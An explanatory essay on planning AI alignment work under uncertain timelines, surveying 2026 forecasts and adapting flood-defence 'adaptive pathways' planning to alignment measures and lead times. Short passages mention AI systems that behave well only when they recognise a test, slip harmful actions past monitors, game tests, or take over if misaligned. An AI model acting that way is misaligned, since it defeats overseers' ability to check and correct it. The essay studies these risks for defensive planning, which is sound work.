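# How much to prepare for AI alignment if advanced AI may be decades away

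## What "decades away" means and how likely it still is

AI alignment means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, within acceptable ethical limits. Researchers look for better ways to train these systems, find out what they have learned, and control them when training has gone wrong. Much of the concern is about systems more powerful than today's, so anyone who funds or directs the work has to judge how much time is left for it.

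A timeline is a probability distribution over the date when transformative AI arrives, meaning AI powerful enough to change civilisation. *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives examples of possible thresholds. AI might be able to take over from humanity if it were misaligned, or have made half of all people permanently unemployable, or have doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord sets the threshold there because the change would disrupt any unfinished plans, so most plans need to produce results before then.

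### Why the threshold changes the date

Many forecasts concern a different event, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, "I do think we're there." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, defines AGI more carefully, on a scale. "Minimal AGI" can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, while full AGI can do everything human minds can, including developing new scientific theories. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. His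 co-founder Demis Hassabis uses the term only for human-level ability across a broad range of cognition, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

Survey forecasts of advanced AI depend heavily on the wording of the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, compares two answers from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires the economy to put the machines to work. These dates are 69 years apart, though a casual reader might take the two events for the same one. Rephrasing a question without changing the definition can move the answer by another ten to fifteen years.

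Definitions matter for short forecasts too. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warns that changing the definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects it within a few years. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that Ord's threshold had been met, because METR measured one field at one company and Ord's threshold is a doubling for science and technology as a whole.

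### The forecasts at the end of 2026

The table lists the main forecasts in rough order of date. Legg's figure comes from an interview that The Decoder covered. The figure for Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind and for years a prominent defender of long timelines, comes from *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast debate hosted by Patel (2026). The figure for the forecasting site Metaculus comes from a reader's comment on the blog of the AI Futures Project (2026), which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*.

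| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 | The Decoder |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows down | Lifland and colleagues |
| Hassabis, 2026 | AGI | Within two to three years | Kanchwala |
| Metaculus, September 2026 | AGI | Median February 2033 | Comment at AI Futures Project |
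| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038 | Ord |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | Patel |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better at every task | Median 2047 | Sarma and colleagues |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 | Sarma and colleagues |

A median doesn't show how uncertain a forecaster is. Ord's 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, which means he gives a one-in-ten chance that transformative AI comes before about 2029 and a one-in-ten chance that it comes after about 2126. He gave the same median and interval in a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026).

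Even people known for short timelines have had wide distributions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, is probably the best known of them. Ord reproduces Kokotajlo's forecast, as it stood in March, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The single most likely year was 2028, the median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord divided the probability by US presidential term, with 28% in the present term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Kokotajlo therefore saw about a one in four chance that no such system would exist by January 2037.

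He would not say that now. In April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than give it up. In November the group shortened its timelines further. Lifland and colleagues now think it likely that in 2027 a company could replace its human researchers with automated ones and do better than a team of the best humans working without AI. The biggest reason for the change was METR's estimate, which they read as implying that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their modelled forecasts had put the chance of a speedup of that size by November at less than 4%.

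Since publishing its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) in August, the group has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its percentages therefore leave out the chance that a treaty or government-imposed pause delays advanced AI, though Lifland and colleagues themselves call for a pause. In the same update, the group's model gave a nearly 90% chance of an automated coder by January 2035. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, thought this overconfident and lowered it to 80%, partly to allow for obstacles nobody has thought of.

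### What AI can already do

In September 2026, AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems, as Todd (2026) recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd compares this with the most recent large survey of AI researchers, from December 2024. More than 1,000 people who had published at top conferences took part, and their median date for AI solving a problem of that kind was about 2054.

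Software has moved almost as fast. In January 2026, the best model METR had measured could complete programming tasks that take a human engineer five hours about half the time. A model released about ten weeks after that one managed tasks of about twelve hours. Ajeya Cotra, who had forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, wrote in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her software forecasts already looked much too conservative (Cotra 2026). She added that the twelve-hour figure is very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours.

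AI's performance on ordinary office work is more uneven. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models regular tasks from their research institute, Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would grade a colleague's. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In an earlier, smaller trial by a colleague, AI failed every task.

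Todd scored forecasts, including his own, against eighteen months of progress. Nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, did worst along with the general public, and AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies expected slightly too much. These results are a good reason to discount the 2047 in the table, since it comes from much the same population whose forecast for mathematics now looks a generation too late. They give less reason to discount slow forecasts of economic change, because most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. Ord's threshold depends partly on AI's capabilities and partly on its effects on the world, and forecasters have so far been more accurate about the effects.

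### The case for a long wait

Those who still expect a long wait mostly accept all this. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, whose title misleads people. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference keynote from July, Narayanan (2026) puts AI on the scale of the industrial revolution and adds, "We're not AI skeptics." He and Kapoor dispute how quickly capability turns into effects. They separate inventing a technology from building useful products and from the slow spread of those products through the economy, as happened with electricity. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up the first stage but not the others, so no single milestone there will suddenly put everyone out of work.

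Narayanan still held this view in 2026, but he made an exception for a future discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The exception is large because Lifland and colleagues expect recursive self-improvement to begin next year. The argument also covers only part of Ord's threshold. Mass unemployment requires AI to spread through millions of workplaces, but an AI able to take over if misaligned could exist in one company's data centre before most firms had changed anything.

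Erdil doubts the idea of a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, the stock of computer chips and human-made data stays roughly fixed, but better AI systems might use it more efficiently to do AI research, which would produce still better systems, and the loop would repeat until ten years of progress fit into six months. Erdil does not deny that the loop exists, but he thinks there is too little evidence to give much credence to its running for so many rounds. He puts the chance over the next three years at 10 to 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. This disagreement accounts for most of the difference between their timelines. Erdil's timeline has also shortened. Ord cites his earlier median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, and Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040. The two targets may not be identical, but if anything the newer one sounds harder.

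Ord himself gave Wiblin several reasons why AGI could be more than a decade off:

- Nobody knows how many abilities are left to master. AI keeps going from poor to near-perfect scores on one test after another, and there may be one more layer behind the current tests or ten.
- Some of the past growth in computing power came from spending more money and from redirecting existing chip production to AI. Neither can go on indefinitely, and new factories take time to build.
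- The recent leaps came in mathematics and coding, where a machine can try a problem repeatedly and check each answer. An AI learning in this way to run a profitable café would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.
- A further conceptual breakthrough may be necessary, and there is no schedule for those.

He gave the interview before the autumn's mathematical results, which fit his third point fairly well because machines can check proofs. Epoch's office tasks fit it less well, because AI got better at them even though they are hard to check automatically. METR's estimate counts against the second point, at least for now, because progress at Anthropic has sped up.

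The newest sceptical evidence comes from data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these data with the task lengths that popular extrapolations imply. An extrapolation from benchmarks implies that the best AI in September 2026 can complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, so the internal figure is about twelve minutes. He also finds that the gap is growing.

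If Naam is right, tidy benchmark tasks are a bad guide to messy work, and plans should give little weight to trend lines fitted to them. It is less clear how much this weakens the case for the shortest timelines. The AI Futures Project had already shifted weight in August from task length to how much AI speeds up programmers, and its November forecast relies mostly on METR's study of Anthropic. Naam has little Anthropic data with which to challenge that study. He blames the company, which made METR redact the most compelling evidence. His complaint seems fair, but it doesn't settle the question.

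### How likely a wait of decades is

Even defenders of long timelines now give dates that would once have counted as early. In her April 2025 essay *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls that before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines thought extremely advanced AI might come in 10 or 20 years. They argued that preparation could take just as long and should start at once. Their opponents saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30 years and thought preparation a waste of time. As late as 2016, one author spent 8,500 words defending the claim that such AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Ord observes that many staunch proponents of long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, so a forecast that was once an argument for starting early is now cited as a reason to relax. An official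 may well hear "long" used in both the older and newer senses. When Toner's essay appeared on a discussion forum, one reader objected that the shift had happened mainly in tech circles, and described a room of computational physicists who laughed at the idea that AI might soon do their jobs.

For planning, 10% to 40% seems a fair range for the chance of a wait of twenty years or more. Fitting a log-normal curve to Ord's median and 90th percentile gives a little under a 40% chance of a wait beyond twenty years, and a little under 30% beyond thirty. Kokotajlo's March forecast left somewhere between 10% and 24% beyond twenty years, and his forecast has since moved earlier. These estimates are rough because they are inferred from other people's forecasts, which use different thresholds. Ord's numbers also predate the autumn's results, which might lower the odds of a long wait, while a deliberate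 slowdown would raise them. A wait of decades is a poor default assumption, but it is still far too likely to ignore.

Wide uncertainty also doesn't let a planner choose whichever date is convenient. Ord compares this to a town near a volcano, where some experts think an eruption could come within a year and others say ten years or more. One year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But if it makes only that plan and the volcano stays quiet for a decade, it has wasted time it could have used to build the earthworks. Like the town, anyone responsible for alignment work has to decide how much to spend on preparing and what to spend it on.

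## Drawing the plan as a set of pathways

The town near the volcano can write the evacuation plan now, survey the ground for the earthworks, and agree in advance what would make it start digging, instead of planning for a single date. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) turned this kind of staged planning into a formal method and tried it on Dutch water management. The method is designed for deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that should produce them. Forecasts of transformative AI fit that description, since there is no accepted model of how far AI can speed up its own development.

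### Asking how a plan fails before asking when

Planners have traditionally designed the best plan for the most likely future, or looked for one fixed plan that would do tolerably well in most futures. Either kind can fail if the future turns out differently. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the Netherlands. Dutch plans relied on the existing national climate scenarios, so when a new generation of scenarios came out, officials had to change regulations and update the plans.

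Planners using the pathways method reverse the usual order of questions. They first ask under what conditions a measure would stop meeting its objective, and then when those conditions might arrive. If an embankment can cope with at most one metre of sea-level rise, one metre is its tipping point. New climate scenarios may move the date when the sea reaches that level by decades, but they don't change the tipping point. Haasnoot and her colleagues call this date the measure's "sell-by date" and say a rough estimate is enough, such as that a measure will probably last 50 years, and will last at least 40 and at most 60.

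A plan can tie the need for better oversight to the point when people can no longer check the AI's work, instead of to a year such as 2030. The plan then doesn't have to change whenever AI forecasters move their dates, which they did several times in 2026 alone, and people with very different timelines can agree to it.

### The steps, tried out on a Dutch lake

The 2013 paper describes ten steps, which are condensed to seven below. Its example is the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies large parts of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry periods. Haasnoot and colleagues simplified the case heavily and relied partly on expert judgement, so their numbers only illustrate the method.

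1. Planners set an objective precise enough that they could tell if they had missed it. For the lake, they wanted a hundred years without floods, with water shortages no more than once in ten years and no harm to nature.
2. They work out when the current policy would stop meeting the objective. The scenarios for climate and population suggested about 30 years.
3. They list other measures and find the tipping point of each. Small improvements to the current system would buy about ten more years. Letting the lake fall further in dry periods would work until 2060 or 2070. Raising it by 1.1 metres every spring would work until after 2100, and so would persuading farmers to grow crops that tolerate salt or drought.
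4. They draw a map that looks like a metro map, with time running from left to right. Each measure is a line, each tipping point is a terminus, and at the interchanges planners can switch to another measure. They remove illogical routes, such as starting with the largest works when these may never be necessary.
5. They score the routes on a card for costs, benefits and side effects. Raising the lake by 1.1 metres would be among the most expensive measures and would drown shallow waters where many species live.
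6. They choose what to do first, and what to do now so that later routes stay open. The first actions here were more flexible water levels and more efficient water use. Nobody would have to raise the lake much before 2080, but planning rules could keep that possible in the meantime.
7. They monitor. They choose signposts, which are quantities or events that show whether the plan still fits, and set triggers, the values at which a pre-agreed action begins. A trigger has to come well before the tipping point, because most measures take years to put in place.

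The dates depend on the objective as well as the climate. Later modelling showed that the team had in effect planned to allow a shortage only once in a hundred years. At the intended standard of once in ten years, the current policy would last about 50 years instead of 30. Policymakers sometimes prefer to keep their targets vague, so nobody can say when a measure has failed.

The map also helped to show where people with different priorities could agree. The team drew preferred routes for three imaginary groups, one favouring government control, one environmental protection and one free markets. All three could accept more efficient water use as the first step, though their routes diverged later. Funders who disagree about timelines may likewise want to start with the same work.

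### The Thames Estuary plan

Planners in Britain developed similar ideas independently, and the best-known result is probably the Thames Estuary 2100 plan for London's flood defences. First published in 2012, the plan covers hundreds of kilometres of walls and embankments as well as the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates that shuts out storm surges. The Environment Agency, which runs the plan, says in *Taking an adaptive approach* that it benefits 1.42 million people and £321 billion of residential property. Every five years the agency reviews how the estuary is changing, and every ten years it updates the plan. According to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021), the agency tracks ten indicators, from sea level and river flows to the people and property in the floodplain.

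The first full update, in 2023, brought two major deadlines forward, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. Owners of defences upstream of the barrier must now upgrade them by 2050 instead of 2065. The agency must decide how to replace or upgrade the barrier by 2040 instead of 2050, so that the new defence is working by 2070.

Rising water only partly explains this. Hatchwell (2021) reports in *Stop Press* that sea level in the estuary has risen by 3.6 mm a year since 1990, compared with an earlier trend of 1.4 mm. Better climate models led to the new upstream deadline. But the agency moved the barrier decision to leave enough time for planning and approval, and it now allows 10 to 15 years instead of five to plan the downstream upgrades. It had underestimated its lead times, the time between starting work and being able to use the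 result.

Until 2040 the agency has to keep its options feasible, and none of the steps described here commits London to a particular design. In 2012 it favoured two options, upgrading the present barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. A later review found that the options now differed much less in their costs and benefits, so the agency put the others back on the list. According to the Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)*, it plans to work out by 2030 how to secure land for whichever option it chooses. From 2035 it will also stop closing the barrier for smaller river floods, which should make the barrier last longer.

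Some experts think the agency is waiting too long. PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* reports that Hannah Cloke, a flood forecaster at the University of Reading, would prefer a decision before 2040. She points out that the present barrier came 31 years after the North Sea flood of 1953. Its designers expected to close it two or three times a year, but in the wet winter of 2013–14 the agency had to close it 50 times, the most its guidance allows in a year. Cloke says nobody had planned for that. Jonathan Bamber, who studies sea-level rise at the University of Bristol, calls the 2040 target "problematic" because the sea is rising far faster than the barrier's designers predicted.

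The agency answered that it would draw up a roadmap of the steps and approvals it needs, and that this could lead to a decision before 2040. Cloke's objection still has some force, because a decision in 2040 leaves 30 years to finish by 2070, and the last barrier took 31. A roadmap is also weaker than a trigger. It may help officials decide sooner, but it doesn't commit them to deciding early if, say, the barrier has another winter with 50 closures.

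### How adaptive plans have performed

There is little hard evidence that adaptive plans lead to better results than ordinary ones. Haasnoot and her colleagues conceded in 2013 that nobody can prove in the short term that a planning method works. Even watching the Thames plan for decades wouldn't be enough, because a rival plan can't be run on the same river at the same time for comparison.

The broadest evidence comes from the 2024 review, which examined 238 papers in depth. Two of its four authors helped invent the method, so they are hardly neutral, but they are frank about its weaknesses. They mostly describe benefits to planning, which don't show how much damage was avoided. Officials became more confident about deciding under uncertainty, considered more options and looked further ahead. On the Eyre Peninsula in South Australia, decision makers and residents were less anxious after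 they understood that they did not have to do everything at once.

Acting on the plans has proved much harder than drawing them. Haasnoot and colleagues found that few pathways anywhere had been fully implemented. Planning law mostly expects fixed plans, officials hesitate to leave developers uncertain about the rules, and politicians have short terms and face pressure from people who want to build now. US courts have rejected adaptive water plans for being too vague about how agencies would meet their legal duties. Monitoring is also weak, since only 13 of the papers specified values that would trigger the next action. In New Zealand, which has used the method for ten years, *Dynamic adaptive pathways planning for adaptation* (2025) describes concrete action before damage occurs as "elusive".

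Staging can also be the wrong choice. Planners on New Zealand's Hutt River offered residents a sequence of flood measures spread over time. Residents wanted to start with the most drastic one, moving people out to make room for the river, because the money was available now and might not be later. They also thought this was fairer to the affected households than years of uncertainty. Alignment funders face the same funding risk whenever they save money for a later stage, because a future board or government may not want to pay for it.

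The Thames plan has done better than most. The agency has carried out its reviews and changed its deadlines in response, as an adaptive plan is meant to allow. But the expensive part is still to come. The agency's estimate of the plan's cost has risen by about half since 2012, to £16 billion, and PreventionWeb found it unclear where the money would come from.

### Earlier proposals for AI

People who work on AI policy have borrowed parts of this approach, but there is little sign that anyone has used all of it. Kilian (2024) proposes studying AI risks with scenario maps and simulations, and recommends adaptive governance. The Centre for Future Generations has written five scenarios for policymakers, which AI World summarises. They vary in how concentrated AI development is and in whether progress takes off or plateaus, so they allow for a long wait for advanced AI. They are meant as starting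 points for planning, though, and a funder can't work out from a set of scenarios which measure should follow which.

In January, two members of Congress and experts from RAND, the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere discussed warning signs of more general and autonomous AI, and "no-regrets" actions that the US government could take to prepare (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). In a pathways plan, the warning signs would be signposts and the no-regrets actions would be first actions. A map would connect them by showing which measure each warning sign should trigger.

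*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* is the fullest proposal. It suggests a new consultancy or software project that would combine adaptive pathways with robust decision making, in which a computer generates thousands of possible futures and analysts look for the clusters where a policy fails. The proposal illustrates the idea with the board game Othello. If a player plans the whole game around the opponent's most likely moves, the plan is useless after the first surprise. A better-prepared player tests a general strategy on billions of games, learns where it does badly, and works out a response for those positions.

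Its author knows of nobody doing this for AI governance and names two obstacles. Think tanks may be too busy to take up the method. Companies and governments also have reasons to keep important developments secret for as long as they can, so a signpost may become visible only when people have to act. Flood planners rarely have that problem because anyone can read a tide gauge.

### A first map for alignment

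A map for alignment needs an objective specific enough that people can tell if they have missed it. One possible objective is for developers to be able to detect and stop seriously misaligned behaviour by any AI system, including one they use only in-house, before it does irreversible harm. This is less ambitious than giving AI goals that reliably match what people want. Like the legal flood standard for a Dutch dike, it is a minimum that every route on the map has to meet. The table lists four measures that could help to meet it.

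| Measure | What people do | Stops being enough when |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human judgement, with tests before release | Reward behaviour that people approve of, then look for bad behaviour | People can no longer tell good work from bad, or the system behaves well only when it recognises a test |
| Monitoring and containment | Assume that the system may be misaligned, restrict its access and check its actions | The system can get harmful actions past the checks, or acts too fast for anyone to intervene |
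| Inspecting the system's internals | Examine the trained network for hidden aims | Inspectors miss flaws that colleagues planted as a test, or developers adopt a design that the tools cannot read |
| An enforced limit on capability | Hold back stronger systems until the other measures catch up | Somebody outside the agreement can build them, or nobody can verify that members comply |

Developers can combine these measures, as London does with its walls and barrier, so they need not follow a strict order. A likely route starts with training and testing, adds monitoring as the systems become harder to judge, and relies more on inspection if monitoring begins to fail. Planners can switch to a limit on capability at any of these points. That limit would probably score worst for cost and political difficulty, but it could provide more time when the technical measures are not ready.

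Planners should first find out whether any of the conditions already hold. In an example map that Haasnoot and her colleagues drew in 2013, the current policy began to miss its targets after only four years. The approach in the first row of the table could also fail early. A computer can check an AI's proof of a theorem, but no such check exists for a research plan or security advice, and experts may be unable to judge the work of a system good enough to advise them.

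The map also shows where a decision today could close a route. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors can read it. A developer who switched to a design that reasons without words would make monitoring much harder and might have to rely on inspection before it was ready. Like keeping land free beside the Thames, keeping that reasoning readable means giving something up now and may turn out to be unnecessary, but readable reasoning would be very hard to get back once lost.

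The table has no dates, so Kokotajlo and Erdil could both accept it and disagree only about how soon AI will meet each condition. But the conditions are much vaguer than a metre of water, and a planner would have to turn each one into a test with a pass mark before using the map to guide spending.

### Where AI differs from the sea

Flood planners can review their plans infrequently because the sea rises slowly. At 3.6 mm a year, the Thames rises less than four centimetres between ten-year updates, or about 3% of the 1.15 metres it could rise by 2100. AI changes much faster, and a planner who looked at the evidence once a year would miss a great deal. Early in 2026, the task length that METR measures more than doubled in about ten weeks, and by November the AI Futures Project's August forecasts were already out of date.

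Rapid AI progress could undermine the pathways method as well as the review cycle. Pathways work best when people can put the next measure in place faster than conditions change. In the software-only singularity that Erdil doubts, AI could pass every tipping point in the table before anyone had finished preparing a second measure, so waiting for one measure to fail before preparing the next would not work. If Erdil or Narayanan is right about a slower path, planners could take the measures more nearly in turn, as London does. The method is therefore most useful if the wait for advanced AI is long, and a planner who gives a long wait a 10% to 40% chance cannot rely on it alone.

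Measurement is also harder for AI than for sea level. A tide gauge measures the height of the water that a wall has to hold back, but AI benchmarks mostly measure what systems can do, while the tipping points in the table depend on the gap between what systems can do and what people can check. The benchmarks are also in dispute, and if Naam is right, they are a poor guide even to what systems can do in real work. Climate planners have measurement problems too. A rise of 3.6 mm a year would add only about 0.3 metres over eighty years, and most of the projected rise in sea level comes from models in which the rise speeds up. Trends in floods and droughts are harder to detect, since natural variation can hide them for decades.

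AI progress also differs from the sea-level rise London plans for because it reacts to the plan. The companies that would carry out most of these measures also build the systems. A method that makes AI more reliable also makes it easier to sell, so good alignment work could bring the next tipping point closer, while an agreement to limit capability would push it back. Planners therefore can't treat a forecast arrival date as fixed, since the date depends partly on what they do. An AI system might even recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

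Flood planning has a mild version of this problem, because people keep building on the floodplain, where the Environment Agency expects the number of properties to double over the next 50 years. The 2024 review notes that pathways studies tend to assume a single planner acting for everyone's benefit, when in practice many people with different aims make the decisions. That assumption is worse for AI, because rival companies and governments may gain by ignoring the plan. An alignment map should therefore show who controls each measure. For example, a philanthropic funder can pay for research on inspection, but only governments can enforce a limit on capability.

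The most serious difference is what happens after a failure. The 1953 flood killed 307 people in England, and the country responded by building the Thames Barrier. A misaligned AI that took over might leave nobody able to respond. Planners can't learn where a tipping point was from such a disaster, so they need wide safety margins and should start preparing the next measure while the current one still seems to work. How many measures they have to prepare at once depends on how long each one takes.

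## Working out how early each kind of work must start

A funder with enough money can shorten some lead times. Ten teams can test ten ideas for catching a deceptive AI system in about the time one team needs to test one. Money helps much less when each stage needs the result of the stage before. Suppose a research group wants developers to rely on a new tool for inspecting trained networks. Doubling the number of researchers would not halve the time this takes. The group first has to build the tool. Colleagues then have to plant flaws in a network to see whether the tool finds them, and a developer has to make it part of its release process before a regulator is likely to require other companies to use it.

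Training people takes time for a similar reason. A supervisor can take only a few students at once, and those students must become researchers before they can supervise others. Trust can take even longer to build, because it usually depends on a track record. Before a government relies on an outside inspector, it will want to see the inspector get several real cases right, and those cases can't be hurried.

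### Ord's case for building capacity first

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Ord asked when an hour of work against threats to humanity's future does the most good. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, a problem Ord calls nearsightedness. Someone who spent ten years on making self-improving AI safer might learn afterwards that AI was not the main danger, that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Other things being equal, an hour of work is therefore worth more the later it is done.

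Ord then gives four reasons for working earlier:

- **Course setting.** A movement that is training specialists for the wrong problem loses less if it finds out early.
- **Self-improvement.** A degree or a better-run organisation is useful for longer if it comes sooner. Ord counts only lasting gains that need little upkeep.
- **Growth.** Money in the stock market might buy twice as much labour in two or three decades. Recruiting can grow much faster, and Ord thinks an early hour spent on it could well yield a hundred hours later. Growth slows once the people who are easiest to reach have joined, and growing too fast can change a movement's values or make it collapse.
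- **Serial depth.** Builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. Deep research may be similar, so a crowd of researchers hired at the end could not make up for a late start.

He is least certain about serial depth. The business examples he knew of covered a couple of years at most, so they are weak evidence for starting research decades ahead.

Ord advised building capacity first and leaving most direct research on particular risks until later. Money, political influence and a base of committed people are worth building up early because they can go to whatever turns out to matter. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of doing it later, and that work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible,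 gives the subject academic standing, or keeps a movement from becoming too abstract to hold together.

This advice assumed a wait of 25 to 35 years, which Ord based on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. Twelve of those years have passed, and his median for transformative AI is now 2038. By his own reasoning, much of the effort should already have moved to direct technical work. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem now, because researchers can experiment on systems that deceive people or game their tests. In 2026 Ord adds that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work today more valuable. The case for starting early on people and institutions has held up better, as long as they still have time to produce results.

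### How long some of this work has taken

In the United States, the median computer science doctorate awarded in 2024 took 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme and 8.3 years from the bachelor's degree, according to official statistics (NCSES, *Science and engineering research doctorate recipients*). A funder who pays for new doctoral places from autumn 2027 can therefore expect the typical student to graduate in 2033. Students can do useful research before they graduate, though, and people who already have the technical background may need only two or three years. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared AI with 28 experienced researchers, who had spent an average of only 2.5 years in AI safety.

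Founding a new research field takes longer. When Allan Dafoe told Ord ten years ago that he was trying to found a field called "AI governance", Ord didn't know what he meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help. Ten years is probably an optimistic estimate for new fields in general, because we seldom hear about the ones that never took off.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known alignment technique, took about five and a half years to go from a paper to mass use. People compare pairs of outputs, and the developer trains the AI to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described the modern version in June 2017 and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI tried it on language models in 2019, used it to make a model follow instructions in early 2022, and used it to train ChatGPT, which was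 released that November. Some of those years went into making language models good enough for the technique to be worth using, so a technique invented today might spread faster.

The time needed to bring a treaty into force varies widely. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to limit them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which came into force in 1989, fifteen years after the warning. But after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments brought a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents into force by October of that year. A disaster can evidently speed up diplomacy, at least when a treaty requires little more than warning other countries of an accident. An enforced limit on AI capability would require much more of governments.

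### The chance of finishing in time

A simple formula turns a lead time into a chance of success. Suppose that, as long as transformative AI has not arrived, the chance of its arriving in the next year is always the same. The chance of still being without it then halves over each period as long as the median wait, m, just as half of a radioactive sample decays in each half-life. A project with a lead time of L years therefore finishes in time with probability

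P = 2^(−L/m)

Ord's median gives m = 12, or about a 5.6% chance of arrival each year. Kokotajlo's March median gives m = 4, or about 16% a year.

| Lead time | Example | In time if m = 12 | In time if m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | A book, or most of a doctorate | 75% | 42% |
| 10 years | A new research field | 56% | 18% |
| 20 years | Two ten-year projects, one after the other | 31% | 3% |

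The formula also gives the longest project that can start today with a given chance of finishing in time. For an 80% chance, the limit is 3.9 years if m is 12 and 1.3 years if m is 4. Whatever the project's length, each year of delay lowers that chance by the same proportion, about 6% if m is 12 and 16% if m is 4.

The deadline may also come before transformative AI does. If inspection has to be ready when monitoring stops being enough, the planner should use the median time until that happens, which could be several years shorter.

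Real forecasts don't have a constant yearly chance of advanced AI arriving. With a median of twelve years, the formula implies an 80% interval of about 2 to 40 years, while Ord's is 3 to 100 years. He puts less weight than the formula does on the next couple of years, which makes sense if AI still has some milestones to pass, and much more on the distant future.

A long tail like this can come from uncertainty about how hard transformative AI is to build. Suppose someone gives even odds to a fast world where the median wait is 4 years and a slow world where it is 40. Each year without transformative AI makes the slow world more likely, so the yearly chance of arrival falls. The overall median is a little over ten years. A twenty-year project has a 37% chance of finishing in time, but the formula with the same median gives only 26%. Kokotajlo's March forecast had a similar tail, with a 10%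 chance of a wait beyond 25 years, while the formula with m = 4 gives about 1%. The formula works fairly well for projects shorter than the median wait, but it underestimates the chance that very long ones will finish in time.

Ord makes a similar calculation for a book. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, including time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for publication, then at least another year for it to influence people. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value he would otherwise have expected, close to the 75% in the table.

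With a median wait of four years for advanced AI, the book would keep only 42% of its value. To be worth writing, it would have to be 2.4 times as good as something that has its effect immediately, and a ten-year project would have to be 5.7 times as good. Ord guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should still choose it about half the time, because the best option is often several times better than the next one. His guess assumes his own timeline, and someone who shared Kokotajlo's would have to drop far more of these projects.

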